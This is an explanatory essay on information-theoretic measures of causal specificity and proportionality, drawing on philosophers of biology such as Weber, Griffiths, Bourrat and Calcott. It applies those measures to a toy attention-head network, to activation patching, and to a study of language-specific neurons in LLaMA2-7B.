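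They are figures for actual influence, which depends on how the cause really varies in some population. Potential influence depends on how it could vary, and researchers usually treat all its possible states as equally probable. Weber considers a coding sequence of 999 bases, which specifies a protein of 333 amino acids. There are 20 amino acids to choose from at each position, so 20³³³ proteins are possible. If all of them are equally probable, the specificity of the sequence is 333 × log₂ 20, or about 1,439 bits. (Weber prints 1,441.6.)

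Even here, the choice of probabilities affects the result. Each amino acid has between one and six three-letter words in the genetic code, so if we treat the words rather than the proteins as equally probable, the figure falls to about 1,378 bits.

Weber also notes that the figures for actual influence do not fully reflect what happens in cells. Cells surely produce some splice variants more often than others, but Griffiths and colleagues had no data on the frequencies. If one variant accounted for half of all DSCAM products and the others shared the rest equally, the specificity of splicing would fall from 15.2 bits to 8.6.

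### The copying head and the gate head

The toy network allows the same comparison between a dial and a switch. Suppose the gate is on in a share $p$ of cases, and write $h(p)$ for the entropy of something that happens with probability $p$:

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

To measure A, a researcher sets it to each of the four names equally often and leaves the gate to vary as usual. The output has an entropy of $h(p)+2p$: there is uncertainty about whether a name appears, and in a share $p$ of cases there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which name. Once we know the setting of A, the only thing left to find out is whether the gate was on. So

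$$I(\hat A;\text{output})=\bigl(h(p)+2p\bigr)-h(p)=2p.$$

To measure G, the researcher turns it on with probability $p$ and leaves A to carry whatever name the prompt requires. Knowing the setting of G removes the uncertainty about whether a name appears but not about which one:

$$I(\hat G;\text{output})=\bigl(h(p)+2p\bigr)-2p=h(p).$$

| Share of cases with the gate on | Copying head A | Gate head G |
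|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.2 bits | 0.47 bits |

The order reverses at one half. When the gate is usually on, most of the variation in the output is between names, which A controls, but when it is usually off, the output is mostly "the", and whether a name appears at all accounts for more of the variation than which name it is.

The share $p$ affects the two heads in different ways. For G, it is how often the researcher chooses each setting. For A, it is a background condition, because A's name cannot reach the output while the gate is off. Suppose the researcher turns G on in half of the runs that measure it, regardless of how often it is on for ordinary prompts. G then always scores 1 bit, the maximum for a head with two states. A still scores $2p$, so the order still reverses at $p = 1/2$.

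Biologists draw a similar distinction between causes that instruct a process and causes that merely permit it. They call a single protein that triggers the growth of a whole body part permissive. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) uses formal measures of causation to explore Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify this distinction. G looks like a permissive cause and A like an instructive one, but G has the higher score at $p=0.1$, so a low score does not reliably show that a cause is permissive.

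### Rare causes with large effects

Schamberg and colleagues point out that winning the lottery greatly affects how much a person spends, but the lottery scores close to zero bits as a cause of spending because hardly anyone wins.

They contrast this with the average causal effect, a standard measure in statistics. It is the expected value of the effect under one setting of the cause minus its expected value under another:

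$$\text{ACE}=E[Y\mid \hat x]-E[Y\mid \hat x^{*}].$$

For the lottery, this is the average spending of winners minus the average spending of everyone else. The result is an amount of money, and it doesn't depend on how often people win.

In the toy network, let $Y$ be 1 if the output is a name and 0 if it is "the". Turning the gate from off to on has an average causal effect of 1, however often the gate is on. Changing A from "Clara" to "Anna" has an effect of 0, because the output is a name as often as before. If $Y$ is instead 1 only when the output is "Anna", the same change to A has an effect of $p$, the probability that the gate is on, however often A carries "Anna".

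The average causal effect avoids one kind of dependence on frequency, but it requires someone to choose two settings and a numerical outcome. A poor choice can make A appear to do nothing. Simoes and colleagues similarly point out that an intervention can reduce uncertainty about an outcome without changing its average, so a cause with real control can have an average causal effect of zero. Most effect-size scores in circuit research are also averages of differences, so they can miss this kind of control too.

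A researcher needs the average causal effect to predict what will happen if the gate is switched off, and mutual information to find which head accounts for the differences between outputs on a set of prompts.

It is also possible to keep the information-theoretic measure and look at one setting at a time. Mutual information is an average over settings, and Schamberg and colleagues build their own measures on the separate terms:

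$$D(c)=\sum_e p(e\mid \hat c)\,\log_2\frac{p(e\mid \hat c)}{p(e)},$$

where $p(e)$ is the average probability of $e$ over all the interventions. The term shows how far one setting moves the output away from its usual distribution. At $p=0.9$, turning the gate off scores 3.32 bits, because it makes certain an output that otherwise appears only one time in ten. Turning it on scores only 0.15 bits. Weighted by 0.1 and 0.9, these give the 0.47 bits in the table. Each of A's four names scores 1.8 bits, so turning the gate off does more to the output than any setting of A. G has the lower total only because the gate is rarely off.

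### Whether dependence on probabilities is a defect

The reversal at one half looks like a fault in the measure. The heads do the same thing at $p=0.9$ and at $p=0.1$, and only the mix of prompts differs. If relevance is a property of a head, that mix should not affect it. Weber makes a similar complaint about actual influence in cells, which he says is so sensitive to how common each state is that comparisons between contexts become difficult.

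Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is well defined only given a probability distribution over the states of the cause. Similarly, how much differences in diet explain differences in weight depends on which group of people we mean. If everyone in the group eats the same food, diet explains none of the differences in their weight.

Choosing the probabilities that give each head its highest score would not fully remove the dependence. This highest score, called the channel capacity, is 1 bit for G. For A it is $2p$ bits, since treating the four names equally is already the best choice. A's capacity still depends on how often the gate is on, because the maximum is over the settings of A and not over the rest of the network. Fixing the gate at "on" would give A 2 bits, but the score would then describe A only under that chosen condition.

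I don't think the dependence is a defect as long as researchers compare heads on the same prompts and say which they used. A task comes with a range of prompts, but researchers choose how to define the task, and this can decide the result. If they use only prompts that call for a name, then $p=1$, A scores 2 bits and G scores zero, even though ablating G would still stop every name from appearing. A low score for actual influence can just mean that the head did not vary in the data.

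### Biologically normal interventions and real prompts

Weber himself proposes considering only the relevant potential variation. In an example he takes from Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, a student who fails a test would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if the student had not stayed out drinking the night before. Only the second possibility is worth the student's time to think about. Weber thinks biologists ignore far-fetched possibilities in much the same way.

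He calls an intervention biologically normal if natural processes, such as mutation or copying errors, could also bring it about with a non-negligible probability, and if the organism can go on functioning afterwards. Swapping a cell's transfer RNAs is not biologically normal, because it would change all the cell's other proteins and kill the cell. One could imagine swapping only the few molecules that build one protein and removing them afterwards, but no natural process does that.

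Splicing passes the test, but Weber argues that its relevant variation is no greater than what we already observe. Griffiths and colleagues had suggested that it is greater, because the splicing machinery evolves. Weber replies that splicing enzymes recognise certain marker sequences in the RNA. Enzymes that recognised different markers would be very unlikely to find a usable set in the same RNA, so they would not splice it at all. The figure for DSCAM therefore stays at 15.2 bits.

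DNA has much more room to vary. Weber allows just two amino acid substitutions in a protein of 333, which gives

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{333\times 332}{2}\times 20^2\right)\approx 24.4\text{ bits}.$$

This estimate is slightly too high, because changing one base in a three-base codon can produce only nine other codons. With nine options per position instead of 20, the figure is about 22.1 bits, still well above the figure for splicing.

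Weber's comparison treats all the reachable variants as equally probable. In reality, nearly every copy of a gene has neither mutation, so if we weighted the variants by how often they occur, the specificity of DNA would be close to zero. Restricting the set of states does not determine how much weight each one should get.

The natural counterpart for a neural network is to use only activations that occur on real prompts. Without some restriction, attention heads have the same problem as transfer RNA. A researcher who could make a head add any numbers to the residual stream could probably make the model output almost any token. In a model with 50,000 tokens, many heads would then score close to the maximum of 15.6 bits.

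The restriction also matters in the toy network. Suppose a researcher counts silence as a fifth state of A and uses all five equally often. Knowing that A is silent doesn't help predict which name will appear, because B takes over. At $p=0.9$, including silence lowers A's score from 1.8 bits to 1.44, even though A is never silent on a real prompt.

But patching with real activations can create a combination that occurs on no prompt, even though each activation occurs on some prompt. For example, no prompt makes A carry "Clara" while B carries "Anna". Read strictly, Weber's first condition would rule out such a patch for the same reason it rules out swapping a few transfer RNAs. Researchers can apply the condition to the state of the head alone, since the purpose of an intervention is to isolate one cause. They can also limit the mismatch by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the name.

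Weber's second condition has no obvious counterpart for prompts. An organism either survives a change or does not, but users can type anything, so no comparable test separates real prompts from unreal ones. A researcher therefore has to choose a collection of prompts and defend the choice.

### Estimating the measure for a real head

Activation patching already provides the kind of intervention that the formula requires. A researcher could estimate the range of influence of a real attention head as follows:

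1. **Choose the task and the outputs to distinguish.** For the name task, these could be each of the names and "anything else". Counting all 50,000 tokens separately would give the head credit for differences that have nothing to do with names.
2. **Choose two sets of prompts.** The source prompts supply activations for the head, and the target prompts supply the background. The mix of source prompts determines $p(c)$, which Simoes and colleagues call the intervention protocol.
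3. **Run the model on the source prompts and store the head's activations.** A head has an activation at every token position, so the researcher must also decide which positions to patch.
4. **Patch each stored activation into every target prompt.** Combining every source with every target ensures that the head's activation is independent of the rest of the prompt.
5. **Record the probabilities of the outputs.** The researcher can use these directly and does not need to sample words.
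6. **Calculate the information.** For each state of the head, average the output probabilities over the target prompts to get $p(e\mid\hat c)$, then put these averages into the formula.

For head A in the toy network, 100 target prompts and one source prompt for each name would require 400 patched runs. If the gate is on in 90 of the target prompts, then for each source name the network would output that name 90 times and "the" 10 times. The entropy of all 400 outputs is 2.27 bits, and the entropy of the outputs for any one source name is 0.47 bits. The difference is the expected 1.8 bits.

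Averaging over target prompts in the last step can hide a real effect. For example, a head might carry only the instruction "use the first name" or "use the second name". On any one prompt, changing the instruction changes the output, so the information is 1 bit. But if every name appears equally often in each position, the output name is independent of the instruction across all the prompts, and the averaged score is zero. A researcher can detect such a head by calculating the information separately for each target prompt and then averaging the results.

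Continuous activations cause a more serious problem, because a real head will almost never have the same activation on two prompts. Suppose a researcher treats every activation as a separate state and patches each one into a single, randomly chosen target prompt. Each state then has only one recorded output, so the output looks perfectly predictable from the state. Even the backup head, whose true score is zero, would appear to score about 2.27 bits, the full entropy of the output.

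The researcher can avoid this in two fairly simple ways. One is to group activations, for example by the name in the source prompt. Grouping can only lower the score, and it misses any influence that comes from differences within a group. The other is to treat each source prompt as a state and try it on many target prompts. With 200 source prompts the score cannot exceed log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so a head with a wider range would need more source prompts. The number of runs also grows quickly. Using 200 sources and 200 targets requires 40,000 runs per head, or 5.76 million for a model with 144 heads.

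Small samples also tend to make scores too high, because chance differences between states look like influence. If a head has no effect and each run uses a new target prompt, a standard approximation for the average error is

$$\frac{(m-1)(k-1)}{2N\ln 2}\text{ bits},$$

where $m$ is the number of states of the head, $k$ is the number of possible outputs and $N$ is the number of runs. With four names, five outputs and 40 runs, a head that does nothing would score about 0.22 bits on average. That is slightly more than A's true score when the gate is on for 10% of prompts. With 400 runs the error falls to about 0.02 bits. Using the same target prompts for every source removes the error completely for a head with no effect, because its outputs are then identical whichever activation the researcher patches in.

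Estimates for heads that do have an effect still contain some error, and better estimators are needed. Simoes and colleagues describe the basic approach of replacing true probabilities with observed frequencies, but leave practical methods and their accuracy to future work. Schamberg and colleagues say that their definitions extend easily to continuous variables, but that estimation is harder. A researcher can at least repeat the calculation with different groupings and with twice as many prompts. If two heads swap ranks when the grouping changes, the data do not support ranking one above the other.

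## One cause to one effect, and selectivity for a task

Range of influence measures how many effects a cause can reliably select. People also call a cause specific when its states pair off neatly with the states of its effect, or when it affects one thing and not others. By these standards smoking is an unspecific cause of lung cancer, because lung cancer has many other causes and smoking has many other effects.

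Woodward uses this example to illustrate what he calls "one cause-one effect" specificity. He applies the idea mainly to whole variables, such as smoking and cancer, but also lets it apply to the states of a single cause and a single effect. For a neural network these are different questions, because one-to-one specificity is about how a head's states pair with the possible outputs on one task, while task selectivity is about how many tasks the head affects.

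### Pairing the states of a cause with the states of its effect

A gene might have four variants in one strain of bacteria, two of which make the bacterium resistant to an antibiotic. In a second strain, the gene might have only two variants, one of which gives resistance. If all the variants in a strain are equally probable, the gene has 1 bit of influence over resistance in both strains. But swapping one variant for another at random always changes whether the bacterium is resistant in the second strain, and does so only two-thirds of the time in the first.

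The example comes from the philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat. Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, proposes a measure that captures the difference:

$$VI(\hat C;E)=H(\hat C\mid E)+H(E\mid\hat C).$$

The term $H(\hat C\mid E)$, the uncertainty left about the cause once we know the effect, is above zero when several states of the cause lead to the same effect. The term $H(E\mid\hat C)$, the uncertainty left about the effect once we know the cause, is above zero when the same state of the cause can lead to different effects. If both are zero, each state of the cause pairs with exactly one state of the effect, so a lower score means the relationship is closer to one-to-one. The gene with two variants scores 0, and the gene with four scores 1 bit because knowing that a bacterium is resistant still leaves two possible variants.

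In the toy network, suppose the gate is on 90% of the time and a researcher sets the copying head A to each of the four names equally often. If the output is a name, it reveals the setting of A. If the output is "the", which happens 10% of the time, all four names remain possible, and that is 2 bits of uncertainty. The other term is the uncertainty about the gate, $h(0.9)$, as in the calculation of A's range of influence. So

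$$VI(\hat A;\text{output})=0.1\times 2+h(0.9)\approx 0.20+0.47=0.67\text{ bits}.$$

For the gate head G, the output always reveals the setting, since only a closed gate produces "the". But when the gate is open, knowing this does not help to predict which name will appear:

$$VI(\hat G;\text{output})=0+0.9\times 2=1.8\text{ bits}.$$

A is therefore closer to one-to-one than G is.

A variable with more entropy tends to have a higher variation of information, so these totals are not quite comparable. Bourrat corrects for this by dividing by the joint entropy $H(\hat C,E)$, which is the uncertainty about the cause and the effect together. The result ranges from 0 for a perfect pairing to 1 for no connection. A scores 0.67/2.47, or 0.27, and G scores 1.8/2.27, or 0.79. The backup head B scores 1, because setting it makes no difference to the output when A carries a name.

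The correction can change which head looks closer to one-to-one. When the gate is on 70% of the time, A has 1.48 bits of variation of information and G has 1.40, so G looks closer. After the division, A scores 0.51 and G scores 0.61, so A looks closer.

One-to-one specificity also depends on how finely a researcher divides the states of the cause. Suppose A has ten distinguishable activations for each name, and all ten have the same effect. Its range of influence is still 1.8 bits, but its variation of information rises from 0.67 bits to 3.99, and its corrected score rises from 0.27 to 0.69. Real heads have continuous activations, so this problem will come up often. Merging the ten activations into one state would solve it, just as merging the bacterial variants by their effect would make the pairing perfect in both strains. Bourrat resists merging the variants because a comparison between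 strains should use the same kind of intervention in each, such as a single mutation. For the same reason, someone comparing two heads should group the activations of both by the same rule.

### Instructive and permissive causes

In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells into a salamander embryo, and the embryo grew a second head. Biologists at first thought that the transplanted cells instructed their neighbours how to build one. Later experiments showed that the neighbours could already do this and that the transplant only triggered it. The transplant was a permissive cause, and the instructions had to come from elsewhere, presumably the genes.

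Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally the less specific ones. Calcott tested this on an imaginary device called a Waddington box. A ball dropped into one of two slots at the top bounces off a set of pins and lands in one of four buckets. The slots stand for a chemical signal in the embryo, and the layout of the pins stands for the genes.

In one layout, each of two slots leads to its own bucket. In another, each slot leads to either of two buckets with equal probability, and the slots share no buckets. The slots have 1 bit of influence over the buckets in both layouts, but they are a reliable switch only in the first. Calcott calls a cause precise when $H(E\mid\hat C)=0$, meaning that knowing the cause leaves no doubt about the effect. On his account, a permissive cause has few states but precisely controls an effect that could have taken many forms, which it can do only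 because of how something else is arranged.

That arrangement is the instructive cause. Calcott simulated about 3.3 million pin layouts and found 5,683 different ways in which they connected slots to buckets. The pins have about 8.2 bits of influence over which of these connections holds. They have only 0.26 bits of influence over the buckets, compared with 0.67 bits for the slots, so a direct comparison would rank the slots above the pins. Calcott instead recommends a "hierarchical" comparison, based on how one cause changes the relationship between another cause and its effect.

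Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott’s permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objects that Calcott overlooked one-to-one specificity. Precision is one of the two terms in variation of information, so Woodward's properties already cover it. Bourrat also thinks that causes can be compared directly if we measure both their range of influence and how one-to-one they are. A permissive cause then has a narrower range and is less one-to-one than the other causes of the same effect, while an instructive cause has a wider range and is more one-to-one.

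A simple radio is a problem for this proposal. If the radio has eight stations and is on half the time, the dial has a wider range than the switch (1.5 bits compared with 1). But the switch is slightly closer to one-to-one, with a corrected score of 0.6 compared with the dial's 0.625, where lower is closer. The dial does better on both measures only if there are at least ten stations. Bourrat accepts this and says that the distinction loses its appeal with fewer stations. It is hard to see why, since a dial with nine stations does the same job as a dial with ten.

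In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott replies that the two kinds of specificity are better kept separate. DNA has an enormous range of influence but is far from one-to-one, because many sequences lead to the same product, and both facts matter to biologists. He also rejects Bourrat's comparison of permissive causes with background conditions, such as the oxygen around a match, because the transplanted cells were permissive even though they were a trigger. In *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity*, Bourrat answers that many biologists do use "permissive" for background conditions. He concedes that studying one cause while holding another fixed can reveal more about how they interact.

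The toy network gives some reason to prefer Calcott's approach. Here are the results of the direct comparison:

| Share of cases with the gate on | A: range of influence | A: corrected variation of information | G: range of influence | G: corrected variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 bits | 0.27 | 0.47 bits | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 bits | 0.92 | 0.47 bits | 0.30 |

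Bourrat's criteria classify A as instructive and G as permissive when the gate is usually on, as one would expect, but swap the labels when it is usually off. This reversal is acceptable in a measure of actual influence, but "instructive" and "permissive" are supposed to describe what a cause does, which does not change with the mix of prompts.

If A is fixed at "Anna", G switches the output between "Anna" and "the". If A is fixed at "Ben", G switches it between "Ben" and "the". G is a precise switch in each case, and A determines which of four switches it is. A therefore has 2 bits of influence over the relationship between G and the output, regardless of how often the gate is on.

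Calcott's account does not fit the toy network perfectly. He cares that a different layout of pins could have made the slots unreliable, whereas G is a reliable switch whichever name A carries. He treats the pins as the background because genes stay fixed while an embryo develops. A and G can both change with every prompt, so a researcher needs another reason to treat A as the background. One possible reason is that G controls only whether A's name gets through, not which name A carries.

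### Neurons for a single language

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) studies task selectivity in a real language model by looking for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese. Le and Li count a set of neurons as specific to a language if removing it harms performance in that language more than in the others, even if it harms the others too. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for neurons that are more active in one language, but Le and Li argue that a neuron can be active without being needed.

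They used LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, and selected the neurons in several steps:

1. Run the model on many texts in each language, and trace each output score backwards through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it.
2. For each neuron and language, measure how far the contributions are concentrated in a few extreme values.
3. Select the neurons for which this concentration is unusually high in the target language.
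4. Set the outputs of those neurons to zero and test the model again in all three languages.

As controls, they removed equally many neurons chosen at random, and neurons chosen by an earlier method based on activity. These are some of the accuracies on a multiple-choice test in each language:

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
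| English set | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese set | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, matched to the Chinese set | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Random, matched to the Vietnamese set | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

The Vietnamese result is the clearest. Without that set of neurons, the model loses 40% of its Vietnamese score, 23% of its English score and 19% of its Chinese score. Each question has four possible answers, so a score of 22.3% is no better than guessing. Removing random neurons lowers the scores far less.

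The other two sets are less convincing. Removing the English set lowers the score by about 24% in both English and Vietnamese. Removing the Chinese set harms performance in Vietnamese more than in Chinese, and it harms performance in Chinese less than removing random neurons does.

Le and Li score each result with the harmonic mean of two fractions, which is high only if both fractions are high. The first is the drop in the target language divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in any other language. The second is the share of the target language's original score that the model lost. The Vietnamese set scores 0.47, the English set 0.33 and the Chinese set 0.08, while the matching random sets score 0.06, 0.13 and 0.15. The activity-based sets all score below 0.04. Their method does worse than the random control for Chinese on these tests, although Le and Li write that it beats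 the control throughout. It beats the control for Chinese on open-ended questions, 0.46 to 0.14. Another language model graded those answers, and Le and Li treat the results only as supporting evidence.

They also removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model, which had received further training. The Vietnamese set still scored 0.43, but the English set fell to 0.11 and the Chinese set to 0.02.

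### A selectivity ratio

A simpler score compares the target task with one related task:

$$S=\frac{d_{\text{target}}-d_{\text{related}}}{d_{\text{target}}},$$

where $d$ is the share of the original performance that the model loses when a researcher intervenes on the component. $S$ is 1 if only the target task suffers, 0 if both suffer equally, and negative if the related task suffers more. With English as the related task, Le and Li's Vietnamese set scores 0.42. With Vietnamese as the related task, their English set scores −0.02.

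The ratio can be high even when the effect is small. The random neurons matched to the Chinese set have a ratio of 0.49 with English as the related task, higher than the Vietnamese set's, although removing them lowers the Chinese score by only 9%. When effects are small, a difference between two tasks may be noise, so researchers should report the ratio together with the effect on the target.

To see how the ratio treats a component that every task needs, suppose the toy network can also complete sentences with the names of cities. A fourth head, D, carries the city, and the gate head G has to be on for either kind of name to reach the output. Turning G off ruins both tasks completely, so G scores 0. Patching the wrong person's name into A ruins the original task and leaves cities alone, so A scores 1. (Ablating A would not work here, because B takes over. Neither task then suffers, and the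 ratio is 0/0.)

The score also depends on which related task is used for comparison. If the network could also do arithmetic without using the gate, G would score 1 with arithmetic as the comparison. The most informative comparison is with a task that plausibly needs some of the same steps.

### Shared components

A low ratio means that G is less distinctive of naming people, but not necessarily less relevant to it. Suppose further training gives D's job to A, so that A now carries both people and cities. Patching A now damages both tasks, and its selectivity falls from 1 to 0. But A does exactly what it did before on every prompt that calls for a person's name. The ratio fell because the network changed how it handles cities, so it cannot measure A's relevance to naming people.

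We may discount a cause for having many effects, but how much we discount it depends on the question. Bourrat suggests that we treat oxygen as a background condition for the lighting of a match partly because oxygen permits so many other events. Variation of information cannot capture this reason, since it is calculated for one effect at a time. An investigator who wants to know why one house burned down and its neighbour did not will ignore oxygen, because both houses had it. An engineer who wants to know how fire works has to include it. Similarly, a selective component helps to explain why a damaged model loses Vietnamese and keeps English, but an account of how the model answers questions in Vietnamese has to include the shared components too.

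Selectivity also matters to anyone who wants to remove one ability without harming others, because intervening on a selective component should have fewer side effects. But a component that serves several tasks can still be relevant to each of them, just as several organs can each depend on the same artery.

A low ratio does give researchers a reason to look more closely at their evidence. A power cut stops every machine in a hospital but reveals little about how any of them works. Similarly, removing a component may damage every task because it pushes later activations outside their normal range, even if the component does nothing in particular for any of the tasks. Patching in activations from similar prompts can help to distinguish such a component from one that does something specific in each task. After the retraining, A and G both have a selectivity of 0. With the gate on, patching A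 changes which person or city the network names, so A has a wide range of influence in both tasks. G carries no information about which name to produce, but both tasks depend on it.

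## Proportionality and the size of the unit described

Proportionality is the idea that a cause should include the detail its effect depends on and no more. The philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrated it in 1992 with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red targets. The pigeon is shown a scarlet target and pecks. Saying that it pecked because the target was red seems better than saying that it pecked because the target was scarlet, since the second explanation suggests that it would not have pecked at a crimson one.

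Researchers face the same choice when they describe a network component. The copying head A has four states if we count only names, but we might count eight or eight hundred if we recorded its activations more finely. Its one-to-one specificity changes with the count, so a standard for choosing the count would help.

### Enough detail and no more

The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* explains the two conditions in Yablo's definition with similar examples. A cause is "enough" for its effect if no more specific version of it makes a further difference. Red is enough for the pecking, because the pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet. A cause is "required" if no more general version of it would also have been enough, so scarlet is not required, because red was enough.

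Sometimes the more specific description is the right one. Suppose a bridge can survive losing a bolt if the bolt gives way gradually. "The bolt snapped" is then too general to explain why the bridge collapsed, and "the bolt snapped suddenly" is about right.

Woodward adapted the idea to variables. In his 2010 version, which Gebharter and Eronen (2023) quote in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, the description of the cause should give accurate information about when each state of the effect will occur, and "only such information". A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets both conditions, but one with a value for every shade fails the second because many shades lead to the same pecking.

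Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz put this in terms of information. As Gebharter and Eronen report their proposal, the most proportional description of a cause C of an effect E is the one that

$$\text{maximises } I(\hat C;E)\quad\text{and minimises } H(\hat C\mid E).$$

The first quantity is C's range of influence. The second is the detail in C that makes no difference to E, which is one of the two terms in variation of information.

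A description can do well on one of these and badly on the other, so Gebharter and Eronen combine them in a single score:

$$\text{PROP}=\frac{I(\hat C;E)}{H(\hat C,E)}.$$

The score equals 1 minus Bourrat's corrected variation of information, so a score of 1 means a perfect pairing and 0 means no influence. Proportionality and one-to-one specificity therefore have the same formula. A researcher comparing one-to-one specificity looks at different causes and groups the states of each by the same rule, while a researcher comparing proportionality keeps one cause and changes how its states are grouped.

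### Three descriptions of the copying head

Suppose A has eight equally common activation patterns, two for each name, because it also records whether the prompt is in the past or present tense. The tense has no effect on the output. If a researcher holds the gate on, the output is always one of the four names and has 2 bits of entropy.

| Description of A | Entropy of A | Influence on the output | Irrelevant detail | Output left unexplained | PROP |
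|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight activation patterns | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.67 |
| Four names | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |
| Two pairs of names | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |

The four names score highest, as they should. The eight patterns give the same control over the output but add the tense, an unneeded detail like the shade of red. Grouping the names into two pairs (say, Anna with Clara and Ben with David) leaves out something that matters, like saying only that the bolt snapped.

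These scores depend on how finely we describe the effect. If we record only whether the output is a woman's name or a man's, the two pairs score 1 and the four names drop to 0.5. The best description of A therefore depends on what we are asking about the output.

The score also determines how heavily excess detail is penalized relative to missing detail. In the table, one irrelevant bit lowers the score less than one missing bit. But if A had 1,024 patterns, 256 for each name, it would have 8 irrelevant bits and score only 0.2, well below the two pairs, although the patterns would still determine the output completely.

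Woodward later stopped counting irrelevant detail against a description. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, by David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, discusses the version of proportionality in his 2021 book, which requires only that a description represent as many of the dependencies between cause and effect as possible. If a light bulb has a ten-position dial, where five positions turn it on and five turn it off, then an ordinary switch is more proportional to the light than the dial by the 2010 standard. By the 2021 standard they are equal, because either gives full control. The eight patterns and the four names would likewise be equal. Gebharter and Eronen say that a similar revision from 2018 abandons proportionality and relies on specificity instead. They seem to be right, since without a penalty for irrelevant detail we have no reason to prefer red to an exact list of shades.

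### Heads, neurons and directions

So far the unit has been a whole head. A researcher could also intervene on one neuron or on a direction in the activations. The same score can compare units of different sizes, as long as one contains the other.

Suppose A's eight patterns come from three parts that are each either on or off. (Real attention heads do not contain neurons in the usual sense, but each number in a head's output can play the same role.) The first part distinguishes women's names from men's, the second distinguishes the two names in each pair, and the third records the tense. With the gate on, the results are:

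| Unit | Entropy | Influence on the output | PROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.67 |
| First and second parts | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| First part alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Third part alone | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |

The best unit is smaller than the head and larger than any of its parts, but the whole head also scored 1 when we described it by four names. We therefore cannot use proportionality to choose between picking out the two useful parts and keeping the whole head while ignoring the tense. The choice still matters because ablating the whole head would also remove the tense, which another task might need.

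Often no set of separate parts is proportional to the effect. Suppose a network stores two numbers, x for whether the name is a woman's and y for the tense, each of them 0 or 1. One neuron carries x + y and another carries x − y, and the output depends only on x. Neither neuron reliably gives x by itself, and the two together also contain y. Their sum is 2x whatever the tense, so the proportional unit is the direction that corresponds to this sum. This is one reason to prefer features to neurons when a network spreads properties over many neurons.

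The measure does not favour features, neurons or heads in general. If the task were to choose between "gives" and "gave", the best unit in this example would be the difference between the two neurons.

### Descriptions that fit too well

The philosopher L. R. Franklin-Hall argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014) that proportionality cannot select the right level of description, mainly because anything with at least two values can count as a variable.

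A variable with only two values, "scarlet" and "cyan", satisfies proportionality as well as one with the values "red" and "not red". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and does not peck at cyan, so each value of the cause pairs with one value of the effect. Proportionality therefore gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet" as the cause. For any event, we can construct a very detailed cause that satisfies proportionality in the same way.

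Activation patching can have this fault if a researcher uses a single pair of prompts, one with Anna and one with Clara, both in the past tense. A then has only two states in the experiment, each with its own output, so PROP is 1 whether or not the description includes the tense. Comparing descriptions on a wide range of prompts avoids this, because the description then has to cover every pattern that occurs.

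Franklin-Hall considers a similar repair, exhaustivity, which requires the values of the cause to cover every way the effect could occur or fail to occur. This rules out "scarlet or cyan", but also "red or not red", because the pigeon would also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated part of its brain. The most exhaustive cause is therefore "red target or food or tickling or stimulation", with "none of these" as the other value. By the same reasoning, ecologists could not explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. They would have to cite a single cause that included foxes, floods, hunters, influenza and earthquakes.

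Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability does not bring the description back down to a sensible level. The combined cause is at first less stable than red alone. The link between red and pecking needs light and a working connection from the eye to the brain, while the combined cause needs those conditions and all the conditions for food, tickling and so on. But we can put the conditions into the cause, as in "red target in good light with an intact visual pathway, or food with enough moving air to carry the smell". The result is proportional, exhaustive and completely stable, but we learn almost nothing from it about why the pigeon pecked.

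Something similar happens in the toy network. Suppose the gate stays on and a researcher sets A to each of its four names and to silence equally often. Described by these five states, A scores 0.59, partly because B determines the name when A is silent. A new variable defined as "the name in A, or the name in B if A is silent" scores 1. But this variable just restates the rule for the output, and it would not help someone who wanted to know which head determined the output.

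We can block this example by requiring a description to refer to the states of one component. Franklin-Hall mentions two more general restrictions. One is to allow only variables that correspond to natural properties, which Woodward would probably reject because he wants to avoid metaphysical commitments. The other, from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can manipulate. This might favour psychological explanations over neural ones, since we can change someone's behaviour far more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. Campbell's restriction helps less with neural networks, because a researcher can overwrite almost any combination of activations.

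### Testing a coarse description

Interpretability researchers have a way to test whether a simple description fits a complicated network. They write the description as a small program and ask whether it is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning roughly that interventions on the program's variables have the same effects as interventions on the corresponding parts of the network. The test for one variable works as follows:

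1. Choose the component that is supposed to correspond to the variable.
2. Take two prompts, a base and a source.
3. Patch the component's activation on the source prompt into a run on the base prompt. In this test, the patch is called an interchange intervention.
4. Run the program on the base prompt, but give the variable the value it has on the source prompt.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of prompts.

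Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree. It allows a description to fit partly, instead of only passing or failing.

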